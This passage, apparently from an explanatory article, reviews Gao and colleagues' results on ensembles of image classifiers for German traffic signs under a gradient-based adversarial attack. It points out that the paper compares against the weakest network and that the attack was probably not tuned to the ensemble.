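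| Attacked, limit 0.05 | EfficientNetB0 alone | 51.1% | 169 |
| Attacked, limit 0.05 | Three networks, weighted | 62.2% | 48 |

*Results from Gao and colleagues for about 6,300 German signs per test. The attack was a multi-step gradient method, and the limit is its perturbation size.*

On clean images, the benefit is small. The combined system made six fewer severe mistakes in one test and two fewer in the other, which could easily be chance. A simple majority vote made as many severe mistakes as EfficientNetB0 alone in both tests.

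The improvement under attack is larger, though smaller than the paper's comparison suggests. Gao and colleagues compare the combined system with AlexNet, the weakest of the three networks, which made 539 severe mistakes at the lower limit. The combined system still made fewer than half as many severe mistakes as EfficientNetB0. But its accuracy hardly changed when the limit rose from 0.03 to 0.05, which suggests that the attack wasn't designed to defeat the three networks together. An attacker who targeted their weighted sum would probably cause more mistakes.
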